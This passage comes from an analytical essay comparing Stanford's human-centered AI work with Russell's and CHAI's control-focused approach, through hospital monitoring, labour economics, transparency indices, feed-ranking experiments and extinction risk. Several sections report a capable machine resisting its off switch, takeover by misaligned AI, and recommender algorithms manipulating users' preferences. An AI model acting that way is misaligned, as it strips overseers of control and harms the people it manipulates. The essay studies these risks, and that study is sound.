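The lecture also describes workshops in which older adults designed a talking device that would learn about their health and report to their doctor. One suggestion was to give the doctor, the nurse, the building's security staff, family and friends different degrees of access. Another was a set of coloured buttons, including a red one to "stop everything" and a yellow one to "resume life". Berkeley researchers had arrived at an off switch by asking when a machine would have a reason not to disable it. The older adults, who would live with the machine, asked for one. Their request is good evidence that they want an off switch, but it doesn't show that a capable machine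 would let them use it.

A third suggestion was a doorway sensor that would detect how much money a carer arrived with and stop them from leaving with more. A team that listened only to users might build it. Landay's community level exists for people like the carer, who is not the user but would be searched by the device at the end of every shift.

### A hospital camera at three levels

Li has worked on AI for health care for a dozen years, partly because she has spent three decades looking after an ailing parent. She imagines software that detects when a patient falls and alerts a person. In November 2026, her institute reported on a video system that monitors intensive-care patients around the clock for early signs of delirium.

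IO+'s *Smart camera eases pressure on nursing staff* (2026) describes such a system in a Dutch project with no connection to Stanford. Cameras at the Catharina Hospital monitor patients recovering from heart surgery. About 10% of these patients have complications on the ward, where staff check vital signs only every six to ten hours. Three cameras point at the patient's head and chest, and software analyses the images day and night, alerting staff to notable changes.

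The users, in Landay's sense, are the nurses and doctors who receive the alerts. The cardiologist Lukas Dekker found it strange that nurses were more reluctant than patients. The nurses needed the system to reduce their paperwork, and Dekker says it saves an average of ten minutes per patient. A team working at this level would also want to know how often the alerts are false, since repeated false alarms may make nurses slower to respond.

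The community includes the patients, whom the cameras film, and anyone else who comes near the bed. Patients wanted privacy whenever they chose, so the developers added a cover that drops over the cameras when someone pulls a cord. A cleaner or a visiting relative might also object to the filming, and would have to ask. The nurses may belong in this group too. In BrainFacts' *Taking a Human Centered Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Li describes hospitals that pay people to check whether clinicians wash their hands, because infections caught in hospital kill more than 90,000 Americans a year. If a hospital also used its cameras for that, the nurses would be under observation too.

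At the level of society, the effect depends largely on how hospitals use the ten minutes. The Dutch researchers intend nurses to spend them with patients, but a hospital short of money could use the same software to give each nurse more patients. The equivalent of Landay's public transit question is whether the hospital should spend the money on more nurses instead of the software.

Going through the levels brings up problems that a test of the camera's accuracy would miss, but it doesn't settle them. A patient who pulls the cord gains privacy and loses monitoring, and a complication could begin while the cover is down. Landay's method makes sure that somebody raises this conflict, but offers no rule for deciding it. An assistance game has the opposite difficulty, since it needs a number for how much the patient values privacy against safety, and somebody has to supply or infer that number.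 Landay said in the 2025 talk that "we're in the really early days of finding the right design processes".

### The economic case for augmenting people

Preferring augmentation to replacement could be no more than sentiment. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, gives an economic argument for it. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford and is a senior fellow of HAI. *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022) quotes his summary, which runs roughly as follows:

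1. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell the difference. Thousands of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs have since aimed, openly or not, to match human intelligence.
2. The better a machine matches people, the better it substitutes for their labor.
3. Workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, both economic and political, and come to depend on whoever controls the technology.
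4. When a machine instead extends what workers can do, they keep the power to insist on a share of the value.
5. Augmentation also creates new capabilities, products and services, and so far more value in the end than imitation does.
6. Technologists, executives and policymakers nonetheless have too much incentive to automate.

Suppose a clerk's work is worth $200 a day to an employer. If a machine can do the same work for $50, the employer has no reason to pay the clerk more than that. Now suppose instead that the $50 machine is useless alone but raises the value of the clerk's work to $350. After paying for the machine, the clerk and the employer have $300 a day to bargain over, and the employer can't get any of it without a clerk.

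However, the employer does not need this particular clerk. If the tool makes a novice as good as a veteran, many more people can do the job, and the veteran's pay may fall even though no machine has replaced anyone. An employer with a fixed amount of work might also dismiss three of seven clerks if four can produce as much with the tool. In his lecture, Landay quotes the Stanford radiologist Curt Langlotz as saying that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". This is meant to be reassuring, but it still implies that some radiologists will lose their jobs. Much of Brynjolfsson's case therefore depends on the claim that augmentation leads to new products and services, which would create work for the extra capacity.

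Another objection is that the choice between augmenting and replacing workers isn't really open. In *Fei-Fei Li*, a blog post responding to Li's 2018 essay, Tony quotes Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University: "If technology can replace human beings on the job, it will." Aoun adds that preventing this would mean changing the basic incentives of a market economy. Brynjolfsson comes close to agreeing. His argument ends with the claim that the incentives are wrong, so it supports changing them more than asking companies to choose augmentation out of kindness. Li makes the related point that higher productivity does not automatically become shared prosperity.

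Brynjolfsson's argument is also hard to reconcile with the institute's own principles. He warns against an excessive focus on human-like AI, while Li and Etchemendy want machine intelligence to be as subtle as a person's. Li's essay offers a partial answer, which is that a machine that understands people better will collaborate with them more naturally. That is plausible, but a machine that understands a patient as well as a nurse does would also be a better substitute for the nurse.

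Stanford's recent work mostly adds measurement. In May 2026, according to a notice in Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that it was a fallacy to think companies can gain productivity from AI only by cutting labor costs, and argued that they can earn larger returns by making employees more productive. In October, Stanford HAI announced dashboards from his lab that track how AI adoption is changing employment and job growth. Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice* reports that he said at a conference in November that he had never seen such a gap between what the technology can do and "what's actually on the ground".

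If he is right about the gap, many employers have yet to decide how they will use AI, and there is still time to influence them. The dashboards should help show which occupations are shrinking. Testing the bargaining argument would take more, such as comparing wage changes at firms that automated a task with those at similar firms that gave workers a tool for it.

### Holding back grants until a panel has looked at the risks

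Stanford HAI has little influence over employers, but it does fund research. It dates the pilot of its Ethics and Society Review to 2021. *ESR* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes a process that a team must complete before it can receive grant money. The team writes a statement of the risks that its project poses to society and says what it will do about them. A panel of faculty from different disciplines across the campus reads the statement and can ask the team to think again.

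Universities already had boards to protect people who take part in experiments. In a trial of the hospital camera, such a board would ask whether the patients had consented. It would focus less on nurses elsewhere who might lose their jobs if the trial succeeded, because they are not taking part in it. The Stanford panel considers people who, like these nurses, are outside the experiment but could be affected by its results.

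The review also happens early, while a team is still waiting for its grant and can easily change the data it plans to collect or whom it consults. Much ethics review of AI research takes place at conferences, once the work is complete and the team has usually collected its data and trained its model. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds in 2021, and that the organizers of another, ICLR, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023.

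*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* says that earlier studies of conference review looked at single rounds and did not examine whether the reviews shape research. The same question applies to Stanford's version, because a panel can get a team to write a thoughtful page about risk without much affecting what the team builds. Bernstein and colleagues were exploring its use in other fields, such as bioengineering and sustainability, but the review applies only to researchers who want a grant from a participating programme. It does not cover a company training a large model with its own money.

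### What the two indices measure

For companies, the institute's main instrument is publicity. It runs two regular measurement projects, and they do quite different jobs.

The AI Index is a survey of the whole field. It first appeared in 2017 and grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that assesses AI every five years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition and is nearly 400 pages long. Its chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. The economy gets the most space, about 60 pages, compared with 45 for responsible AI.

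In April 2026, the AI Index team mainly concluded that AI is advancing faster than people can measure and manage it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes improving capabilities, accelerating investment and spreading adoption, with the systems for governing and evaluating AI "falling dangerously behind". By a November update, investment had passed $1 trillion, and the team found public sentiment and labor market results more uneven than it had previously thought.

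The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and more like an audit. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. Researchers at Stanford HAI and its Center for Research on Foundation Models produce the index with others at Princeton and MIT. Wan, the first author, is at UC Berkeley.

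The team writes 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it, and an example of a good disclosure. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. For one group of indicators, a company must disclose its five main sources of each type of training data, such as licensed data or data from users. The team then collects evidence, partly by asking companies for reports, scores each company out of 100, and discusses the result with the company. In 2025 it contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Six of the 13 had not prepared a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to help search.

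| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). No company disclosed enough about how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, which matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen.

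Part of the 17-point fall since 2024 comes from changes in method. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14 according to the paper and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49. Part of the earlier rise also came from a change in method, since 2024 was the first year companies could disclose new information in reports to the team.

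Some of the decline is nonetheless real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%.

The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score very well by revealing everything about a dangerous model, and a cautious company that kept its methods secret would score badly. In May 2026 Landay argued for transparency on the more modest ground that nobody can tell whether AI systems are safe or harmful without knowing what is in them. The index may have had some effect on disclosure rules. Wan and colleagues say that the 2023 edition contributed to the transparency requirements for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act.

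### Is "human-centered" too broad to exclude anything?

Few people would say they oppose human-centered AI, so the label may offer little practical guidance. Capel and Brereton (2023), in *What is Human-Centered about Human-Centered AI?*, mapped the published research that uses the term. They found it applied to work ranging from explaining models' decisions to AI ethics, with considerable ambiguity about what it means to design or evaluate a human-centered system.

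Landay noticed that people inside the institute also meant different things by the term, and at first he thought that might be useful. He later decided that the institute would be more effective if its members agreed on what distinguishes a human-centered project. In his view, an AI researcher who picks a health problem but ignores the effect on doctors, patients and society is not doing human-centered AI. Neither is a sociologist who studies an algorithm's effect on workers only after an employer has introduced it.

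The institute might have trouble meeting that standard. The AI Index and the Transparency Index largely measure what companies have already built and released, so on a strict reading they resemble the sociologist's study. Relaxing the standard for measurement projects is probably sensible, since their results can inform the next design, but "human-centered" would then cover both designing a system and reporting on one.

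The augmentation principle is also harder to apply than it sounds. Li uses the monitoring of hand-washing in hospitals as an example of how AI can augment people. Hospitals employ people to do this monitoring, and she calls the process expensive, erroneous and subjective. Software that did it better would help the hospital and protect patients, but it would presumably put the monitors out of work. In her essay, Li allows for automating the repetitive and error-prone parts of jobs. Some jobs consist almost entirely of such work, and the principle leaves unclear whether replacing those workers counts as augmenting everyone else.

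Defenders reply that a university institute has to be broad. In McKinsey's *The case for human-centered AI*, Landay said that AI will be everywhere, so the institute needs to include every field, along with the different values and outlooks each brings. He added in the MBZUAI talk that computer scientists have no training in thinking about communities or societies. This is a good reason to have lawyers, doctors and historians as members, but a weaker one for a loose definition of human-centered AI, since members of a medical school, which is also broad, can still agree that some things are not medicine.

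The objection therefore works against the slogan but less well against Landay's version of it, because a team that took his public transit question seriously could end up abandoning its project. The institute mostly lacks anyone with the power to insist that teams consider the question. The Ethics and Society Review comes closest, because its panel can delay a team's funding.

### Trials and audits compared with proof

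Li told *Issues in Science and Technology*, "I don't know exactly how ibuprofen works; most people don't." People trust the drug anyway because public and private researchers have studied and evaluated it, and she wants publicly funded researchers to do the same for AI. She would accept something closer to a good series of drug trials than to the proof Russell wants.

The research behind Landay's smart buildings shows what trials can offer. He cites a 2022 experiment in which 412 people experienced rooms with natural or artificial materials, natural or artificial light, and more or less diverse images of people. Natural materials and windows reduced stress. An architect can use this finding, and no theorem could have supplied it, but it describes averages in a laboratory and doesn't guarantee the same effect for a particular person in a particular office.

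Trials are especially poor at detecting rare failures. Suppose the hospital camera detects 300 emergencies in a row. Its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 emergencies without a miss, and even then the result would hold only for patients and wards like those in the trial. Where a single failure could be irreversible, as Russell fears with very capable machines, it would be too dangerous to learn the failure rate this way.

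A proof can cover untested cases, but only if its assumptions hold. The mathematics of the off-switch game gives the rate of human error at which a robot stops deferring, but not how often people actually misjudge. To measure that in a hospital, someone would have to observe a ward and count how often nurses dismiss an alert that turns out to be real.

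## Does harm come from the objective or from the institution that sets it?

In both the off-switch game and the case of the hospital camera, somebody has already decided what the machine is for. Russell thinks harm arises mainly because that decision leaves something out. On the sociotechnical view, common in human-centered work, it matters more who made the decision, for whose benefit, and what they stood to gain. Both accounts can fit the same event, so it is hard to choose between them in the abstract. Social media feeds are a good test because researchers at both universities have run experiments on them.

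A feed has far more posts than anyone will read, so an algorithm ranks them. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter (now X) ranked posts in April 2023 by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

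### Clicks as the wrong objective

In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that the solution for an algorithm that maximizes clicks "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to learn what each user likes and supply more of it. He thinks people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm gets more clicks by making users more extreme, even if nobody at the company intends it. He repeated the argument in his BBC Reith Lectures, where, according to Computing's *Social media*, he described the user's mind as part of the environment that the algorithm learns to modify.

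A 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes Russell's passage and asks what evidence supports it. Some evidence comes from a Berkeley study by Russell and colleagues. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, certain recommender systems in the study tried to manipulate users' preferences and moods. The team also proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that keep users' preferences closer to how they would develop naturally.

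The evidence from real platforms is weaker. Studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step. When researchers working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 election, they found no effect on polarization. The evidence is much better for the more modest claim that engagement ranking favors posts that make people angry.

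### What the companies knew

Calling an objective "misspecified" suggests that somebody made a mistake. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam et al., 2023) describes engagement as a proxy for users' satisfaction and, ultimately, for the platform's revenue. If the company wants revenue, engagement may be quite a good objective. Unlike King Midas, who went hungry because of his own wish, a social media company can profit from an objective that harms other people.

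Companies also knew that engagement was an imperfect measure of what users value. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* reports that some platform employees agree with the critics, and that Meta has worked on using more direct feedback from users. Facebook has surveyed people about whether posts were good or bad for the world. These efforts suggest that some employees were trying to correct the problem. It would take internal documents to show whether managers knew how much harm they were causing and carried on anyway.

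One way to distinguish a mistake from a choice is to see what a company does after someone points out the problem. In August 2026, a Stanford-led study pointed one out at X. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' article in Fast Company Middle East, explains that X's algorithm gives heavy weight to replies, and that people reply more often to posts they disagree with. The co-author Ziv Epstein says in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that the meaningful mismatch was in replies, which were only 6.8% of interactions. Stanford University's (2026) summary, that people engage more with content they disagree with, is therefore too broad. X's managers can reduce the weight on replies if they consider this an error, but if they leave it alone because angry users stay longer, the objective is working as they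 want it to.

If X adopted an assistance game with the company as the person the machine serves, the machine would learn what X's managers wanted, ask them when it was unsure and leave its off switch alone. It might still fill the feed with outrage. Russell could reply that his first principle refers to human preferences, not the owner's, so this would be a misuse of his idea. That seems right, but the principle gives the company no reason to install the machine he has in mind.

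Blaming the institution isn't enough either. A public broadcaster with no advertisers that sincerely treated clicks as a sign of what its audience values would probably promote many of the same posts. Narayanan argues in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that people often blame either algorithms or human behavior for problems that the two produce together. For example, American politicians, who don't work for the platforms, became less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention, and no engineer had to write incivility into an objective.

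### What Twitter users said they wanted

CHAI funded the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, several of whom were at Berkeley. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

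The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers vary. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD). They left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD). Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less (0.18 SD).

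Engagement was a tolerable guide to what these users wanted, except in politics. This supports Russell's complaint about the objective, but it complicates his third principle, that human behavior is the ultimate source of information about preferences. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. A machine that learned only from time spent would have inferred that they preferred that feed. Answering a survey is also behavior, but someone has to decide how much weight to give it relative to a click.

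The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The algorithm also influenced the comparison feed to some extent, since people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

### Writing a social value into the objective

Jia and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tried to replace engagement with what they call a "societal objective function". They start with a concept social scientists already know how to measure and turn the measurement into instructions for a language model. They then check the model's ratings against people's and use the model's ratings to order a feed. Their example was anti-democratic attitudes, which political scientists measure with eight variables, including dislike of opposing partisans, support for political violence and distrust of people in general.

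In their first experiment, two of the researchers rated the posts by hand. Of the 1,380 American partisans who took part, all but a control group read 60 political Facebook posts in a mock feed, for about seven minutes on average. Moving the most anti-democratic posts to the bottom reduced animosity towards the other party by 0.25 SD, and replacing them with pro-democratic posts reduced it by 0.20 SD. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.75. In a second experiment with 558 people, which used GPT-4's ratings instead, animosity again fell by 0.25 SD. Neither downranking nor replacement reduced engagement or made people rate the feed worse.

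Seven minutes with a mock feed is a weak basis for predictions about real platforms. The new objective can also be misspecified. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) prints GPT-4's instructions for rating a post's support for partisan violence. A post gets a 1 if it has no support for violence, no name-calling and no exaggerated emotion, a 2 if it has name-calling or exaggerated emotion but doesn't support violence, and a 3 if it has all of these features. A post that calmly recommends attacking political opponents, without insulting anyone, doesn't fit any of the three scores. GPT-4 may well rate such a post sensibly, but this is the sort of omission Russell warns about, and it was made by careful experts with good intentions.

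Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, applied the method to real feeds on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder posts before they appeared. The extension counted a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. After three days without changes, some participants saw hostile posts lower in their feeds for a week, while others saw extra hostile posts at random positions. Each group had its own control group.

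The team's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79, so either effect could be very small. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people about five points less angry while scrolling, but the researchers found no emotional effect in the survey afterwards. They found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X.

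The experiment covered only partisans who used X in a desktop browser and already saw a fair amount of political content, and it didn't follow them beyond the next day. The researchers moved posts without deleting any. Jia, who worked on both projects, told Northeastern University that they were wary of removing posts because of "censorship concerns".

### Six months on three platforms

Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) ran a much longer test. CHAI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) offered $60,000 in prizes for ranking algorithms that might be better for users and society. Expert judges evaluated the entries, and the organizers chose three and added two of their own. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the results for 9,386 people who used either one of these five algorithms or the ordinary feeds on Facebook, X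 and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025.

Two of the algorithms promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. A fourth showed people posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

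Together, the five algorithms reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. They narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier Stanford experiment, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 degrees comes from people cooling towards their own party. Individually, only the algorithm that added news and the one that also demoted outrage had statistically significant effects. The researchers found no effect on empathy, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even for the algorithm that added news.

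The organizers announced the results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. This was true on X, where people spent 0.32 minutes more per day, but they spent 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall (0.038 SD), mainly because of the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes.

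The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people read social media on their phones. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned that way. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, many soon dropped out, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups. Google's Jigsaw unit helped pay for the two algorithms that used its own software. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking, which is plausible but can't be tested with a browser extension.

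The effect in Stray's experiment is about a tenth of the one Jia and colleagues found with their mock feed. The measures differ, so the ratio is rough, but it is a good reason not to expect effects found in the laboratory to be as large outside it.

### Similar remedies, same incentives

Without the names attached, a reader would have trouble telling which university each study came from. *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a Stanford guide, explains the browser-extension technique that Stray's team extended to several platforms. Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, worked on both Stanford experiments and on Stray's. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the off-switch paper, is also one of Stray's coauthors.

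In practice, Stanford researchers accepted Russell's idea that the objective was wrong and wrote a new objective. Berkeley researchers relied on surveys and field trials rather than the proofs that CHAI's aim calls for.

None of them changed what the companies gain from the existing feed. The team needed an extension because, in the words of the Mediators Foundation's project page, "We can't change platform code". Piccardi and colleagues mention that platforms lack strong incentives to deal with polarization. Bernstein and his coauthors are more hopeful in the Stanford HAI commentary, where they blame a "failure of imagination" more than a political impasse. They think platforms could do better on several values at once if engineers modeled those values explicitly.

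The result on X gives their optimism some support, since a feed that reduces polarization and holds people's attention longer would cost the company little. The Facebook result is harder to reconcile with that optimism. A loss of 0.37 minutes (22 seconds) a day would be barely noticeable to one person, but across a billion users it would total about six million hours a day. A company that sells advertising has an obvious reason to refuse the new objective, even if all its engineers agree that it is better for users.

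The harm therefore seems to arise from the objective, but it can continue after people understand it because of the institution that sets the objective. Russell's account is more useful to an engineer who has permission to change the feed. If nobody has that permission, a better objective will mostly remain a research result until a regulator, users or advertisers give the company a reason to adopt it.

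### Whose preferences count when people disagree?

Even a company that wanted to serve its users would have to decide what to do when users want different things. Milli and colleagues came across this problem when they built a third feed from the tweets each participant most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

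Each reader got more of what they asked for, while the people they disliked remained targets. An assistance game that served one reader at a time could have the same result, unless that reader cared about the targets. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a larger pool might have included civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome. They also tried breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets, which largely solved the problem but added a value of their own to what the readers had asked for.

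An obvious alternative is to add up everyone's preferences, but that requires comparing one person's amusement with another's annoyance, and there is no agreed unit for doing so. Suppose 60 supporters of one party and 40 of another share a feed. A post mocking the smaller party is worth +3 to each member of the larger party and −4 to each member of the smaller one, for a total of 180 − 160 = 20. A post about repairs to a local bridge is worth 0.1 to everybody, for a total of 10, so the mocking post ranks first. If the mocking post is worth −5 to each of its targets instead, its total falls to −20 and the bridge post ranks first. People would also have a reason to exaggerate how much a post bothers them.

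Some platforms avoid the addition by looking for posts that people on both sides approve of. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) notes that X and Polis have tried such "bridging" algorithms, with varying success. In Stray's experiment, the algorithm that looked for posts that appealed to both parties had no significant effect on polarization by itself, and it reduced time on X. It also relied on a language model's estimate of what an average Republican and an average Democrat would value, rather than on input from actual Republicans and Democrats. A more serious drawback is that bridging favors whatever is already uncontroversial. In 1955, a post calling for racially integrated schools in the American South would have failed a test that required approval from both supporters and opponents of segregation.

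Another option is to let people choose their own rules. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users rerank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. This respects individual differences, but the Stanford HAI commentary warns that very few users change default settings, so somebody still has to choose the default. Personal settings also do little for someone mocked in other people's feeds.

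Bernstein and his coauthors suggest combining democratic participation with a bill of rights. Participants could argue, change their minds and object to the options they are given, which they can't do when a machine adds up their existing preferences. A bill of rights could protect some speech, including the post about schools, even if most people disliked it. Their proposal fits the sociotechnical view better than the others because it changes who makes the decision.

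A public process would also be hard to organize. People with time and strong opinions are more likely to take part, and the largest platforms have users in many countries. An authoritarian government could use such a process to impose its own values. In the United States, it is unclear whether the First Amendment would let the government influence a feed's values at all. Adding up preferences can at least include people who would never attend a meeting.

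None of the experiments gave the public this kind of role. Jia and colleagues think that participatory processes might suit the choice of values, but they took the values they used from political science and wrote the rating rules themselves. In Stray's project, academics judged the entries. The participants agreed to join an experiment but had no part in deciding that less partisan hostility was worth a slightly worse time online. An AI in an assistance game might treat their dissatisfaction as a reason to restore the old feed. An elected body could decide to accept the loss, but it would have to defend that decision to the people using the feed.

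## How much weight extinction and loss of control deserve

Russell puts loss of control ahead of most other harms because he thinks people who lost control of very capable machines might never regain it. By contrast, a company that regrets changing its social media feed can usually change it back. In 2014 Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark wrote that the short-term impact of AI "depends on who controls it", while the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes their warning. Stanford's researchers on AI and society mostly study who controls AI and for whose benefit. Russell and his coauthors thought these questions mattered only as long as somebody could control the machines.

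### What Russell and Li have said

By early 2026 Russell was describing the problem as one of power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that at least matches people across most kinds of thinking. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he asks how AGI's makers expect to "maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves". He says "everyone loses" no matter who wins the race to build it.

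People often learn how dangerous a technology is from its accidents. Russell mentions Chernobyl and the crashes of early jet aircraft, which set back nuclear power and aviation. But investigators could study those accidents, and engineers could then build safer reactors and aircraft. If a machine took control from people and kept it, nobody could correct the next version. Waiting for conclusive evidence is therefore unsafe, because that evidence would be the disaster itself. This argument is strong if such a machine is possible, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

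Li has been skeptical about extinction risk but willing to discuss it. In November 2023 she told Fortune's newsletter Broadsheet that it was "a worthy discussion to have", but that she was "much more concerned about the potential catastrophic social risks", listing disinformation, the impact on democracy, job disruption, bias and invasions of privacy. The same month, in MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*, she called such risks "more pressing and urgent". She was blunter by May 2024, when Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse* quoted her as saying that talk of extinction had been "blown out of control" and that the idea "belongs to the world of sci-fi", though she still saw nothing wrong with thinking about it.

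Li uses "catastrophic" differently from the safety camp. She means damage to livelihoods and institutions, which could ruin millions of lives without threatening the species. The two kinds of harm may also be connected, since a country where disinformation has left people unable to agree on basic facts would probably regulate dangerous machines badly.

They also disagree about the machines themselves. In September 2024 Li argued that exaggerated talk of existential harm ignores that AI is a physical system, which sits in data centers and depends on human society, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI* (2024). On this view, people can always reach the machine. Russell would reply, as in the off-switch game, that a capable machine may have a reason to stop them from switching it off. Even if the machine doesn't resist, a hospital or bank that relies on it all day can't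 turn it off without hurting people.

Someone who thinks extinction deserves little attention might believe that it is very unlikely, that it is far off, that nobody can usefully prepare for it yet, or that preparing for it takes attention from people AI is already harming. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them varies widely.

### How likely and how soon

The published probabilities are hard to compare, and none is a measured frequency. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5% if AI reaches human-level intelligence. According to the news site Infobae, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes extinction within the next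 decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for things going very badly, which could include outcomes short of extinction. Only Hubinger's figure covers a set period, and the survey figure depends on AI reaching human-level intelligence, which may not happen.

Noema's essay on the "illusion" of existential risk makes the case for a much lower figure. It argues that predictions of extinction by a rogue AI rest on dubious assumptions about how intelligence, technology and society develop, and that a superintelligent system would face many physical limits. It also argues that researchers would have several natural checkpoints at which to deal with smaller problems before they grew. A key disagreement with Russell is whether those checkpoints would work. They are useful only if people can see what the system is doing and can still stop it.

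A low probability of extinction may not justify ignoring the risk. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be eight million of the roughly eight billion people alive today, before counting future generations. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower the bar for taking it seriously should be. He also asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks.

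This arithmetic is easy to abuse, because anyone can invent a catastrophe, assign it one chance in a million and claim that it outweighs a real problem. The estimate needs some support, such as a mechanism or a pattern of smaller failures. Russell's mechanism is that machines built on the standard model tend to protect their objectives. That justifies a serious research effort, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

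Russell is less alarmed about timing than his warnings might suggest. In the same Hindustan Times interview, he said that AGI was "still several major breakthroughs away" and that making language models bigger would not produce real intelligence. Amodei's timetable is much shorter: Infobae reports that in September 2026 he warned that a misaligned AI might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Russell's argument doesn't depend on Amodei being right, because it requires only a chance that machines will become more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them.

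Li's phrase "pressing and urgent" mixes timing with importance. If uncontrollable machines are 20 years away and learning to control them will take 25, the work is already five years late, although nothing has gone wrong yet. If the work will take only five years and researchers need to see the machines before they can do it, there is a good case for spending most of the money today on disinformation and problems with AI in lending.

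### Does early work help?

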